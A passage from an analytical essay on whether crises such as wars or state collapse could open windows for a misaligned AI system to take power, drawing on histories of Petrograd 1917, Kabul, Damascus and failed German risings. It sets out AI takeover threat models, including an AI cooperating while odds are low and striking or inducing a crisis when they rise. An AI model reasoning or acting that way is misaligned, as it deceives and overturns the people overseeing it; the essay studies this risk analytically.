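# Could crises in the age of AI weaken states enough for an AI system to take power?

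## The argument that a crisis could give an AI system its chance

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human societies against the wishes of the people in them. Most scenarios begin with a sudden jump in AI capability or a coordinated betrayal by systems that people had trusted. Some writers focus instead on the condition of the states that an AI system would have to overcome. A state that can pay its soldiers and count on their obedience is much harder to overcome than one that can do neither, so an AI system's best opportunity might come during a crisis.

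The argument starts from a puzzle about people who try to seize power. *Collections* (2026), a historian's primer on insurgency and protest, points out that insurgents usually lose, especially against independent governments fighting on home ground. Modern states have armour, artillery and aircraft, while most insurgents have small arms. The leaders of a home government also have nowhere else to go, so they fight on long after a foreign occupier would have left. Yet small armed groups have taken whole countries, as the Bolsheviks did after seizing Petrograd in 1917. Many equally small groups have failed, so size cannot explain the difference, but timing might.

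A weaker side can win if something stops the stronger side from using its strength. *Collections* uses the Taliban as its model. They never came close to beating the American military in open battle, but they won because American voters stopped believing the war was worth fighting. That took almost twenty years. A lost war or a bankrupt treasury can disable a state much faster, and the challenger doesn't have to cause either.

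The sociologist Theda Skocpol made the classic statement of this idea in *France, Russia, China*, borrowing a line from the historian Christopher Lasch: "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution". Skocpol compared three great revolutions with cases where revolution failed or never came. Peasants in all of these countries always had grievances, but the condition of the administration and the army varied. Organised revolutionaries could have much effect only after both had broken down. Many of the groups that rose in Russia in 1917 had also risen in 1905 with similar programmes, but they lost the first time because the tsar could still rely on the army.

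### What counts as a window of state weakness

A *window of state weakness* is a limited period in which a state cannot put down a challenger that it would normally defeat. In a *vanguard seizure*, a small, organised, armed group captures a state without majority backing or a large army of its own. The historical evidence for the argument about AI comes from vanguard seizures, with an AI system in place of the small group.

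Two kinds of breakdown matter most. One is *elite fracture*, a split among those who run a state that is deep enough to stop them acting together against a challenger. In France in 1787 and 1788, for example, the monarchy had run out of lenders and needed to reform its taxes, but the high courts, whose judges belonged to the propertied classes, blocked the reform. When the crown tried to override the courts, army officers from the same privileged background were unwilling to suppress the resistance. Skocpol traces the general breakdown of authority to that reluctance.

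*Army disintegration* is the point at which so many soldiers desert, mutiny or stand aside that the state cannot use force. Scholars have long treated the army as the deciding factor in revolutions. According to *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), a Spectator review of a book by Katharine Chorley, her main thesis is that the conduct of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. Barany (2013), in *Armies and Revolutions*, started from the same premise and asked how analysts could predict which side the generals would take.

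A period of state weakness differs from a coup, in which people inside the state turn its own forces against its leaders. A coup requires forces that still obey orders. Protection against one danger may do little against the other. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* quotes the political scientist McLauchlin, who found that the armies of regimes well defended against coups can still fall apart, with soldiers going directly into rebellion. An AI system that gained command of an intact military would be carrying out something closer to a coup, so the history of collapsed states would be of little use in judging its chances.

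A crisis can also bring down a government without weakening the state. If a cabinet falls during a slump or a lost war but the police, the tax office and the army carry on as before, a small armed challenger is no better off. Many serious contests for power also end without a revolution. In *Revolutions Against the State*, Beck uses the sociologist Charles Tilly's term "revolutionary situation" for a contest in which two or more blocs make effective and incompatible claims to control the state. A claim is effective when the faction behind it has the loyalty of a significant part of the population.

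The third contrast is with a society slowly coming to depend on machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence because machines replace them as workers, officials and decision-makers. States and markets serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and that need would disappear. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system sought power, and there may be no moment when one seizes it.

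Slow and sudden processes can combine, though. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how smaller harms accumulate and wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event brings an unrecoverable collapse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a similar path to catastrophe, in which harms such as disinformation and unemployment make one another worse, and assumes that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. In both accounts the collapse itself is the disaster, whereas the argument that a crisis could give an AI system its chance also requires a challenger able to take advantage of the collapse.

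### Christiano's claim about heightened vulnerability

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a scenario in which AI is widely deployed and training has produced some systems that seek influence for themselves. Early on, these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Meanwhile, society hands over more of its functions, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from its position after a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well before one. "An unrecoverable catastrophe would probably occur during some period of heightened vulnerability," Christiano writes, giving as examples a conflict between states, a natural disaster and a serious cyberattack.

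Christiano offers two reasons. One is that recovery would first become impossible during such a period. As an invented example, suppose that a society's capacity to recover from mass automation failure starts at 20 points and falls by one point a year as dependence grows, and that recovery takes at least 10. In calm conditions, the society stays safe for ten years. But if a war in the sixth year temporarily removes 5 points, capacity drops from 14 to 9, and the society becomes unable to recover four years early, during the war.

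The first dangerous moment will come in a crisis only if crises are frequent enough relative to the speed of the underlying change. In the same example, if capacity fell by five points a year, the society would reach the line in two years, quite possibly in peacetime. Christiano allows for this, and expects very fast AI progress to look more like the traditional story, in which a single powerful system takes its creators by surprise.

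The other reason is that a crisis can trigger a cascade of failures. A local shock pushes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for, their failures can cause others, and frightened people then make things worse.

Neither reason implies that a crisis is necessary. Christiano also describes a bloodless takeover, in which armies and bureaucracies automate until one day their leaders give an order and the automated systems don't carry it out. In the discussion below the essay, war and fast progress are factors that would make matters worse, but the scenario is meant to work under something like business as usual.

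Christiano's period of vulnerability is also broader than a window of state weakness, because it concerns a whole society's ability to recover, not only a government's ability to defeat a challenger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar phrase, "state of vulnerability", for a lasting condition in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once some catalyst appears. The two ideas complement each other, because an AI system without that kind of lasting access could do little with a crisis.

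### The four premises

The argument that a crisis could give an AI system its chance has four premises:

1. Small groups succeed in taking states mainly when those states are already weak.
2. Shocks in the age of AI could weaken decisive states in the same way.
3. An AI system could turn that weakness into lasting control.
4. An AI system could cause the weakness itself.

A *shock* is a sudden event that strains a state, such as a war, slump, epidemic or infrastructure failure. A *decisive state* is one whose capture would matter for control of AI, because it holds much of the world's computing power or military force. *Lasting control* is power that continues after the crisis ends and the challenger's opponents recover.

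All four premises assume that some capable AI system seeks power, and they concern what it could do. Such a system would be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It would not have to be conscious. Whether such systems will exist is a separate, unsettled dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that the evidence does not justify extreme confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

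**Premise 1** has the most research behind it. *Revolutions*, Beck's review of the field, lists external strains on states and brittle regimes among its consistent findings. But the premise applies less to AI than it may seem to. Skocpol's three cases were agrarian monarchies, and in each of them widespread peasant revolt accompanied the collapse of the state. The revolutionaries did not have to create that unrest, and an AI system might have nothing comparable to rely on. Skocpol also counts only a handful of successful social revolutions in history, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

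If premise 1 is false because small groups can also bring down healthy states, then crises have no special importance and the danger is always present. If it is true, that is partly good news, because when opportunities for a takeover are rare, a takeover that depends on one is harder than one that could happen at any time. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that an AI system could take over easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the system has to weigh what it would lose by failing against what it could have by behaving well.

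Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 60%. If the chance in an ordinary year were 5%, it would keep cooperating. If a crisis raised the chance to 70%, it would attempt a takeover, even though its goals had not changed. A long record of good behaviour in quiet times would therefore be weak evidence about behaviour in a crisis.

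**Premise 2** depends on the word "decisive". States do break down, but seldom the ones with the largest data centres. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that fragile states in long wars may hand intelligence and administrative work to AI systems because they have too few capable officials left, which would give a misaligned system more information and autonomy. They call their whole case linking such wars to loss of control speculative, and it depends on these states getting highly capable AI. Even if they are right, an AI system with a foothold in a poor, war-torn country would still be far from controlling the world's computing power.

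Other writers expect the strain to reach the leading powers. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Catastrophe through chaos*, describes moving away from Christiano's scenario towards a "powder keg", in which competition between companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and unreliable AI systems all become acute within the same few years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank. Both accounts make a crisis in a decisive state easier to imagine, but neither shows an army dissolving or a government losing the ability to use force, which is the kind of weakness premise 2 requires. If that premise fails, an AI system could still take power in ways that don't depend on a broken state, such as through a coup or a society's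 slow dependence on machines.

**Premise 3** distinguishes a takeover from a disaster. The opportunity a crisis creates is temporary, because wars end, governments reorganise and outside powers intervene. A challenger that does well in the confusion must still hold on as its opponents recover their strength. If an AI system could not do that, the result might be enormous damage followed by a human recovery.

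Whether the rarity of windows offers much protection depends on **Premise 4**. Deliberately creating a window is called *inducement*. If inducement is impossible, the frequency of wars, slumps and epidemics limits the danger, and defenders can concentrate their precautions on those periods. History gives some support to this more reassuring view. In Skocpol's account, foreign pressure and resistance from landed elites brought the old regimes down, and organised revolutionaries had a major effect only afterwards.

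A misaligned AI system might have a stronger reason than human revolutionaries to hasten a crisis. *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers a system whose successor may have a different goal. The system loses little by leaving the opportunity to its successor if their goals are similar. But if the goals are very different, a better opportunity in twenty years is worth almost nothing to it, and it has to choose between cooperating, trying to take power early with a low chance of success, and trying to bring on a crisis.

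## How states had weakened when small armed groups took power

The first premise is that small groups succeed in taking states mainly when those states are already weak. Petrograd, the Russian capital in 1917, is a good place to test it, because a rising failed there in July and the Bolsheviks took the city in October. The party and the war were the same both times, so whatever changed in between is a better clue to what a small group needs than a comparison of distant countries would be. (Dates in 1917 follow the Russian calendar of the time, thirteen days behind the Western one.)

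### Petrograd from February to October 1917

Russia's enormous losses in the First World War don't by themselves explain why the state collapsed. According to Sumpf's *War Losses (Russian Empire)* (2018), about 5.5 million of 16 million soldiers died or were wounded, and 3 million were captured. Counting only the dead and wounded, Russia appears to have suffered less than France or Germany. In *Russian Empire*, Sanborn (2014) argues that the army remained a dangerous force until the middle of 1917, and that generals near the front and the government in the rear made the upheaval much worse by mismanaging civilian life. By late 1916, food was running short in the cities and the police were warning of riots.

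Strikes and demonstrations began in Petrograd on 23 February 1917. On the 26th, garrison troops helped suppress them, about 100 people died, and the government seemed to have won. The next day more than 65,000 of the garrison's 180,000 soldiers mutinied, and by 1 March nearly all of them had joined the uprising. Taylor's *The Army and the Revolution, 1917* gives the fullest account of the generals' part. The high command first sent several divisions to retake the city. Then the chief of staff, Mikhail Alekseev, told their commander to wait because he feared that fighting behind the front would wreck the war effort. Alekseev polled the commanders at the front, and all of them favoured the tsar's abdication.

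So the old state fell before any small group tried to take it. Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, was still in Switzerland and did not return until April, with German help. After the fall, two bodies claimed authority in the capital. The Provisional Government, drawn at first mostly from liberal politicians, held the ministries. The Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, had the loyalty of the garrison. On 1 March the Soviet issued Order No. 1, which set up soldiers' committees and told soldiers to obey the government's military orders only when those orders were consistent with the Soviet's decisions. The government could do little without the Soviet's approval, an arrangement known as "dual power".

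In June the government ordered an offensive, which collapsed, and in July one general reported that many units had become "undisciplined armed crowds". Early in July, workers, soldiers and sailors in Petrograd, including Bolsheviks, tried to force the Soviet to push the government aside and take power. The Soviet's moderate socialist leaders refused. According to *Violence to Velvet* (2017), a centenary essay on the revolution, the Bolshevik leadership also opposed an immediate seizure, because the party lacked enough support in the soviets. The government then announced that it had evidence that Lenin was working for Germany. Several wavering regiments sided with the government and troops arrived from the front. The rising was over within days, and Lenin went into hiding for 111 days.

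The state was already very weak in July by the standards of most revolutions. The war was going badly, the army was falling apart and two authorities were competing for control of the capital, Petrograd. Yet the government found enough soldiers there to survive.

That changed after a quarrel between the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, and the army's new commander, General Lavr Kornilov. In August the two were close to agreeing on harsher military discipline, and Kerensky had asked for a cavalry corps to be near the capital in case of trouble. A former minister named L'vov then visited both men. He told Kornilov that he spoke for Kerensky, and he told Kerensky that he brought an ultimatum from Kornilov. Kerensky checked the story with Kornilov by telegraph, but neither man said what the message was. Kerensky dismissed Kornilov for treason, and Kornilov rebelled. On Taylor's reading of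 the evidence, Kornilov had no plan to seize power until then. The cavalry halted outside Petrograd without firing a shot.

A misunderstanding had split the elite. Conservatives felt that Kerensky had betrayed them, while soldiers suspected their officers of plotting against the revolution and began arresting them. The Bolsheviks, who had opposed both sides, gained most. In September they won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet, and Leon Trotsky, who would organise the seizure of the city, became the Soviet's chairman.

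In October the government announced that it would send part of the Petrograd garrison to the front, so most of the garrison stayed neutral or sided with the Bolsheviks. The Soviet formed a Military Revolutionary Committee, which between 21 and 23 October took political control of the garrison and gained the fortress facing the Winter Palace, where the government met. When the Bolsheviks moved on the main public buildings, the defenders were mainly military cadets and a women's battalion. Even the Cossack units in the city refused to fight for the government.

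By the evening of 25 October more than an entire corps was on its way from the front to help the government, but General Cheremisov, who commanded the nearest front, ordered it to stop. He had said of an earlier order to prepare troops, "This is political and has nothing to do with me." Kerensky tried again with a Cossack general, but soldiers resisted and railway workers caused delays, and most of the reinforcements were held up. On 30 October about 1,000 government troops faced between 10,000 and 20,000 armed men on the Bolshevik side, and the Cossacks chose to negotiate.

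Trotsky later estimated that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people took an active part in seizing the capital. They could not have beaten the garrison of 180,000 that the city had in February if it had fought them. The table shows what had changed since the summer.

| | July 1917 | October 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Petrograd Soviet | Moderate socialists led it and refused power | Bolsheviks had the majority |
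| City garrison | Divided, with some regiments backing the government | Mostly neutral or pro-Bolshevik |
| Troops from the front | Reached the city | Stopped, delayed or too few |
| Government and high command | Cooperating, despite disputes over discipline | Divided since the Kornilov affair |
| Bolshevik leaders | Thought a seizure premature | Had decided on one and had a committee to run it |

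The table omits hunger, war-weariness and dual power because they were present in both months. They may have been necessary for the seizure, but they can't have been enough. The comparison is limited because all five conditions changed within a few months, which makes it hard to say which mattered most, and because the July rising was never a full attempt to seize power.

Events elsewhere in Russia help to separate the garrison's role from other causes. The revolutionary Victor Serge, in his history of the Bolsheviks' first year in power, writes that the soviet in Tashkent took power on 20 September and that government troops suppressed it. In Kazan the soviet took power before Petrograd did, and a participant recalled that the garrison of 40,000 would not have let the local leaders refuse. Both cities belonged to the same collapsing state, but the soldiers in them behaved differently. These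 are only two examples, and one rests on a participant's memory, but they support the same conclusion as the comparison between July and October.

The October seizure of power was also less the work of a small group than the number of fighters suggests. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the Constituent Assembly election a few weeks later, but Taylor stresses that they had considerable support in the major cities, and the national congress of soviets endorsed the new government. Military cadets resisted much harder in Moscow, where the Bolsheviks won only after a week of fighting that killed more than 1,000 people. They then had to fight a civil war for several years to keep control of the country.

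### Two armies that stopped fighting

In July 2021, US President Joe Biden said that Afghanistan's government had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban. The Taliban had been taking rural districts since May. They captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. President Ashraf Ghani fled the same day. Days earlier, American officials had said the capital might hold out for up to three months.

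The figure of 300,000 was misleading. It included the police, and commanders had padded the rolls with soldiers who had deserted or never existed to collect their pay. The actual forces relied on American air support and on foreign contractors to maintain their aircraft. The United States was withdrawing both under an agreement it had made with the Taliban in 2020, without the Afghan government. Many units went unpaid or ran out of ammunition and food. The Taliban, often through local elders, offered safe passage to those who surrendered, and each surrender gave the next garrison less reason to hold out.

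The Syrian government fell almost as quickly. On 27 November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and its allies attacked from the north-western province of Idlib. They held most of Aleppo within three days and took Hama on 5 December. Damascus fell on 8 December, eleven days after the offensive began. Estimates of the group's strength ranged from about 10,000 to 30,000 fighters, and its allies added more. The Syrian army had well over 100,000 soldiers on paper, many of them badly paid conscripts. President Bashar al-Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half on 4 December, but by then whole units were abandoning their positions.

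Syria also allows a comparison over time. Large numbers of soldiers deserted after 2011, and the government lost much of the country, but it survived because Iran, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and later the Russian air force fought for it. Assad's own army had been weak for years, but by late 2024 it no longer had the outside help that had made up for this, because Russia was committed in Ukraine and a war with Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah.

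These two cases support the claim that an army's size matters little once its soldiers expect to lose. They are weaker evidence that very small groups can take power. The Taliban had fought for two decades, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had governed territory and trained its forces for years, so both came closer to having armies than the Bolsheviks did in October. Their final offensives were short because long wars had already greatly weakened both states.

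### Risings that met a loyal force

Germany in January 1919 looked much like Russia in 1917. It had lost the war, its emperor had abdicated in November, and the old army was breaking up as soldiers went home. The governing socialist coalition had just split. On 5 January hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Berlin, and armed groups occupied the newspaper district. A committee that included the communist leader Karl Liebknecht declared the government deposed.

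The committee expected the city's troops to join it, but they did not. Even the sailors' division that had fought the government at Christmas stayed neutral. The government assembled loyal units and the first Freikorps, volunteer forces that former officers had raised. These forces retook the newspaper offices, and the rising was over in about a week.

Berlin is a harder case for the first premise than it may seem. The regular army had largely disintegrated, the elite was seriously divided, and the crowd in the streets was as large as any in Petrograd. The government survived because it could quickly find other armed men who would fight for it. When Kerensky looked for replacements in October, he found only about 1,000 Cossacks. So an army's disintegration gives a small armed group a chance to take power only if nobody can replace the army in time.

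In Hamburg in October 1923 the crisis was economic. Hyperinflation had destroyed the currency, and French and Belgian troops were occupying the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. The German Communist Party, encouraged by Moscow, planned a national rising but called it off when other socialists didn't support it. The Hamburg branch went ahead anyway. On 23 October a few hundred armed communists attacked more than twenty police stations, hoping to seize their weapons. The police regrouped and put the rising down within about two days. Around 100 people died, counting all sides.

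The communists in Hamburg had the advantage of surprise, and the population was in distress, but the police and the army kept obeying orders. Two weeks later, Adolf Hitler's attempt to seize power in Munich ended when the Bavarian police opened fire. Both attempts failed during the same national emergency, which shows that a slump can ruin millions of people and still leave the state able to use force against a few hundred of them.

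### What theories of revolution require

The cases bear on an old disagreement about which part of a society has to give way. Writing during the First World War, Lenin, in *The Collapse of the Second International* (1915), listed three symptoms of a "revolutionary situation":

1. The ruling classes can no longer rule in the old way, and a crisis among them opens a gap through which popular anger escapes.
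2. The suffering of the oppressed classes becomes sharper than usual.
3. As a result, ordinary people become much more politically active.

Lenin thought that no party could control these changes, and that they were not enough to cause a revolution. He argued that the revolutionary class also had to be able to act strongly enough to break the government, which would never fall unless someone toppled it. He called this the "subjective" condition. He gave Germany in the 1860s and Russia in 1859–61 and 1879–80 as examples of revolutionary situations that did not lead to a revolution.

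Lenin's account fits Petrograd well, which is unsurprising because he led the seizure of power there. But it is hard to prove wrong, because if a crisis passes without a revolution, one can say that the subjective condition was missing. In 1915 Lenin saw a revolutionary situation in most of the advanced countries of Europe, but added that nobody could know whether revolution would follow. Within four years the monarchies of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary had fallen, while the British and French states came through the same war intact. Neither Kabul nor Damascus fell to a mass movement in its streets, so Lenin's third symptom does not seem necessary when the challenger already has fighters.

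Katharine Chorley, who saw the army as the deciding factor, argued in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) that rebels cannot beat a government that fully controls its armed forces and can use them to full effect. Goodwin (2015), in *Armies and the Art of Revolution Revisited*, calls the book a "neglected classic". Chorley's rule fits Petrograd, Kabul and Damascus better than an account based on popular anger does. It also draws attention to ordinary soldiers. Taylor points out that theories of military coups mostly ignore conscripts, assuming they will follow their officers, while in 1917 the gulf between officers and men was the army's most important division. The case of Berlin suggests that the rule should count every force the government can call on, not only its regular army.

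Chorley's rule doesn't explain why an army stops obeying. In the monarchies Skocpol studied, the cause was foreign pressure and resistance from landed elites, whereas the Afghan state lost the foreign support that had paid for its army.

Barany argues that analysts can make a "highly educated guess" about how generals will respond to a revolution if they know enough about the army, the state it serves, the society around it and the external environment. Russia in 1917 shows how difficult this can be. The revolution threatened the officers' authority and sometimes their lives, so a theory based on the army's interests would predict that they would intervene. Taylor finds that most of them did very little, because they had been trained to stay out of politics and wanted to keep fighting the Germans. When some generals did send troops, soldiers and railway workers stopped them from arriving.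 An analyst would therefore have needed to know whether anyone would carry out the generals' orders, as well as what the generals intended.

McLauchlin's finding that armies can fall apart even where rulers have guarded against coups applies especially to regimes built around one leader. Such leaders often keep able officers away from the capital and out of positions where they could speak for the whole army. According to Inkstick Media, McLauchlin attributes about 75% of armed takeovers to forces from outside the military, just over 13% to coups and 11.2% to armies that split. Armies are more likely to split when a personal regime falters or when foreign backers stop supporting a unifying leader. Syria in 2011 is one example. In 2024 most Syrian soldiers went home, which gave the rebels a similar advantage even though no part of the army changed sides.

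### Malaparte's objection that technique is enough

In *Technique du coup d'état* (1931), the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte compared eight cases, according to the description in Tikhanov Library's *Coup d'État*, and concluded that taking a state is a technical problem that does not depend on a country's conditions. A government guards its ministries and parliament, he argued, but a modern state depends on power stations, railways and telephone exchanges. A small team of trained specialists could seize these and leave ministers unable to run the country. In his view, Lenin supplied the political strategy in 1917, but Trotsky's tactics won, and they would have worked in any country.

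If Malaparte was right, the first premise is false. That would be especially worrying in the case of AI, because a capable AI system might be very skilled at finding and disabling the technical points of a state.

Trotsky (1932) replied in a Copenhagen lecture, *In Defence Of October*, which quotes the claim that an insurrection "needs nothing" and treats it as absurd. He asks what Lenin's strategy was for if tactics could succeed anywhere, and why successful revolutions are so rare if they need only a few technical recipes. He argues that the war put the same demands on every country and broke the weakest first. By the autumn of 1917, peasant revolts had spread to about three quarters of Russia's districts. A revolutionary party in such a country is like an obstetrician performing a Caesarean, because it can carry out a revolution but cannot create the conditions for one.

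Trotsky had reasons to argue this way. As a Marxist in exile, he wanted the October Revolution to be the work of history and the working class, whereas Malaparte had credited it to a small group's technique. The argument from rarity is also weaker than it sounds. Successful seizures might be rare because few people have the necessary technique, even if that technique would work against any state.

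A better test is to compare cases where the technique was fairly similar but the conditions differed. Che Guevara, who had helped Fidel Castro win power in Cuba in 1959, took the same method of guerrilla war to Bolivia in 1966. The Bolivian army captured and killed him the next year. Kamrava (2019), in *From Rebellion to Revolution*, attributes the failure partly to a lack of recruits. Guevara was at least as experienced in Bolivia as he had been in Cuba, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain it.

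France in 1917 also offers some evidence against Malaparte's claim that the Bolsheviks would have succeeded just as well against Raymond Poincaré as against Kerensky. Poincaré was president that year, when soldiers in roughly half of the French infantry divisions refused to attack. The mutineers mostly kept holding their trenches, though, and the army restored discipline within a few months. No group tried to take Paris, so this is not a direct test, but it suggests that the French state could rely on more obedience than Kerensky's could. In 1920, right-wing troops took Berlin and the German government fled. A general strike then stopped public services and officials declined to cooperate, so the new rulers held the government buildings but could not govern from them, and they gave up after four days.

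Malaparte's view still holds in a more modest form, in that skill affects whether anyone seizes power when conditions make it possible. Even in a very weak state, somebody has to recognise the opportunity and act on it competently. Lenin had to spend much of October persuading other Bolshevik leaders to move at all. An AI system with unusual skill might therefore succeed with an opportunity that human groups would waste, although the evidence from Bolivia and Berlin gives little reason to think that skill is enough without favourable conditions.

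Cuba fits the first premise less well. Castro landed there in 1956 with 82 men. The army soon killed, captured or scattered most of them, but the government fell two years later. Kamrava counts Cuba among the "planned revolutions", in which revolutionaries set out to create the conditions they need. The Cuban army did lose its will to fight before the government fell, but the guerrillas had helped cause that. So a state that is weak when it falls may have been stronger when the challenge began.

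### Crises in which nobody took power

The evidence so far comes mostly from famous cases, which are a biased sample. People study Petrograd because the Bolsheviks won. Countries whose governments survived a lost war and a mutiny interest historians of revolution less and rarely appear in the comparison. There is also a risk of judging a state weak because it fell, which would make the first premise true by definition.

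Two kinds of cases are missing. We need crises in which nobody took power to judge how dangerous a crisis is, and failed attempts against healthy states to judge whether a state must be weak before a small group can take power. If there were many such failures that left little trace, the first premise is stronger than the famous cases suggest.

Statistical studies deal with part of this problem by counting quiet years as well as violent ones. The best known is *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, who worked for a CIA-funded task force. It covers every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003, and defines "instability" as civil war, the sudden collapse of democracy or central authority, or mass killing by the state. Even on this broad definition, the study found only 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country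 observed for one year), which means that instability began in 1.9% of them.

For 117 of the episodes they had usable data from two years earlier. They matched each one with three stable countries from the same region and year, and looked for the factors that best told them apart. They expected to need a complicated model, but four variables did the job:

- **Regime type**, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy.
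- **Infant mortality**, which serves as a rough measure of living standards and public services.
- **Conflict in the neighbourhood**, meaning armed conflict in at least four bordering states.
- **State-led discrimination** against a minority.

With these, the model correctly classified about 80% of the countries that became unstable and 82% of those that did not. Regime type mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times higher in a partial democracy with "factionalism" than in a full autocracy. Factionalism means polarised, uncompromising competition between blocs pursuing their own narrow interests. If the odds for a full autocracy were 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%, the odds for the factional democracy would be 37 to 200, a probability of about 16%.

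The finding supports the emphasis on divided elites. But it might be circular, as the political scientist James Vreeland argued, because the coding of factionalism takes some low-level political violence into account, and violence is part of what the model is meant to predict. In response, Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. Inflation, recession and public debt did not improve the forecasts once the four variables were included.

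The more demanding test of the model covered each year from 1995 to 2004. It ranked the world's stable countries by risk using only data from earlier years, then checked what happened to the riskiest fifth.

| | Instability followed | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 |

This shows the selection problem. Only 18 of the 251 country-years in the riskiest fifth, or about 7%, ended in instability. But 18 of the 21 countries that became unstable, or 86%, had been in that fifth, so someone who studied only those 21 would overestimate how often fragility leads to collapse. Weakness is still a useful warning, because the risk in the riskiest fifth was far higher than the 0.3% for everyone else.

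Even the 7% overestimates how often a small group takes power, because most of the outcomes were civil wars or changes of regime, and a civil war often leaves the government in place. The model also leaves out countries where conflict is already under way, so it would exclude Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model performed best in 1995–2004, the period of the test, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 were only part of the reason. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A pattern from the late twentieth century may therefore not hold in a period of advanced AI.

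The states that matter most for AI had the two types of regime with the lowest odds of instability. Goldstone and colleagues classed China as a full autocracy and the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, as full democracies. These labels are now more than twenty years old, and a country can move from one type to another. A larger limitation is that no two great powers fought a full-scale war between 1955 and 2003, the period the data cover. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how such a war affects the states that fight it.

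## Whether war between great powers would bring states down

The Bolsheviks seized Petrograd in the fourth year of a war between great powers, the few states strong enough to fight one another on the largest scale. The United States and China are both great powers, and together they hold most of the world's computing power for AI. A war between them is therefore the most obvious way for a decisive state to become weak.

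This idea combines three claims: that AI makes such a war more likely, that the war would badly weaken the states fighting it, and that the weakness would extend to their armies and elites. A small challenger benefits only if the last two are true, and AI adds to the danger only if the first is true as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war over some period is 10%, the chance that it badly weakens a decisive state is 50%, and the chance that this state's army then stops obeying is 20%. The chance of all three events is 1%. If AI doubled the risk of war, the combined chance would rise to 2%.

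### How a fast shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states so often fail to reach one, and his answer is known as the *bargaining account of war*.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 points. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side suffers 10 points of damage. Fighting therefore gives A an expected 60 − 10 = 50 points and B an expected 40 − 10 = 30 points. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points is better for both than a war.

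One reason they might still fight is *private information*. Suppose A has secretly built a cyberweapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. It now expects 80 points from a war, but B still believes the old figure and won't concede more than 70. A could tell B about the weapon, but B might think A was bluffing. If A proved the weapon worked, B could start building a defence against it.

The other main reason is a *commitment problem*, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose both states know that B will soon have much better AI, and that this will cut A's chance of winning from 60% to 20%. B could then expect 70 points from fighting, so it would never leave A more than 30. A can expect 50 points from fighting today, if the war settles the matter for good. B would promise to let A keep 50 points, but it would have no reason to honour the promise once it was stronger.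 A therefore has a reason to attack now.

Whether A has this reason to attack depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift. If A's chance were going to fall only to 55%, a later settlement could still give A up to 65 points, so A would not have this reason to attack.

AI could make both problems worse by speeding up technological change. If AI systems took over much of scientific research, military technology might change within months, and each government's knowledge of its rivals would go out of date just as fast. Promises between states also depend on the expectation that breaking them will bring retaliation later. A state that got far enough ahead might escape retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might decide that its best chance was to fight first.

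Leaders also make mistakes, and they would have no similar period to learn from. Strong national pride could rule out settlements that would leave everyone better off, such as giving some powers to an international body.

AI might instead make war less likely, for example by helping states check whether their rivals are keeping agreements. But if AI is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of war by the same factor, the average risk goes up. Suppose the risk of all-out war is 0.5% a year, and AI is equally likely to make it ten times smaller or ten times larger. The average of 0.05% and 5% is about 2.5%, which is five times the original risk.

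### Why many researchers expect deterrence to hold

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift military power so drastically. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could not safely invade a country that has nuclear weapons. AGI usually means AI that can match or outperform people across a wide range of tasks. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it far too dangerous to conquer. A rival with a booming economy and excellent drones would face the same danger if it invaded a nuclear-armed country.

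To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed its enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers all at once, in an operation that nobody could test under real conditions. Fearon stresses that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. Even with only 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is about 37%. The other side could also add decoys or, if missile defences became very good, smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

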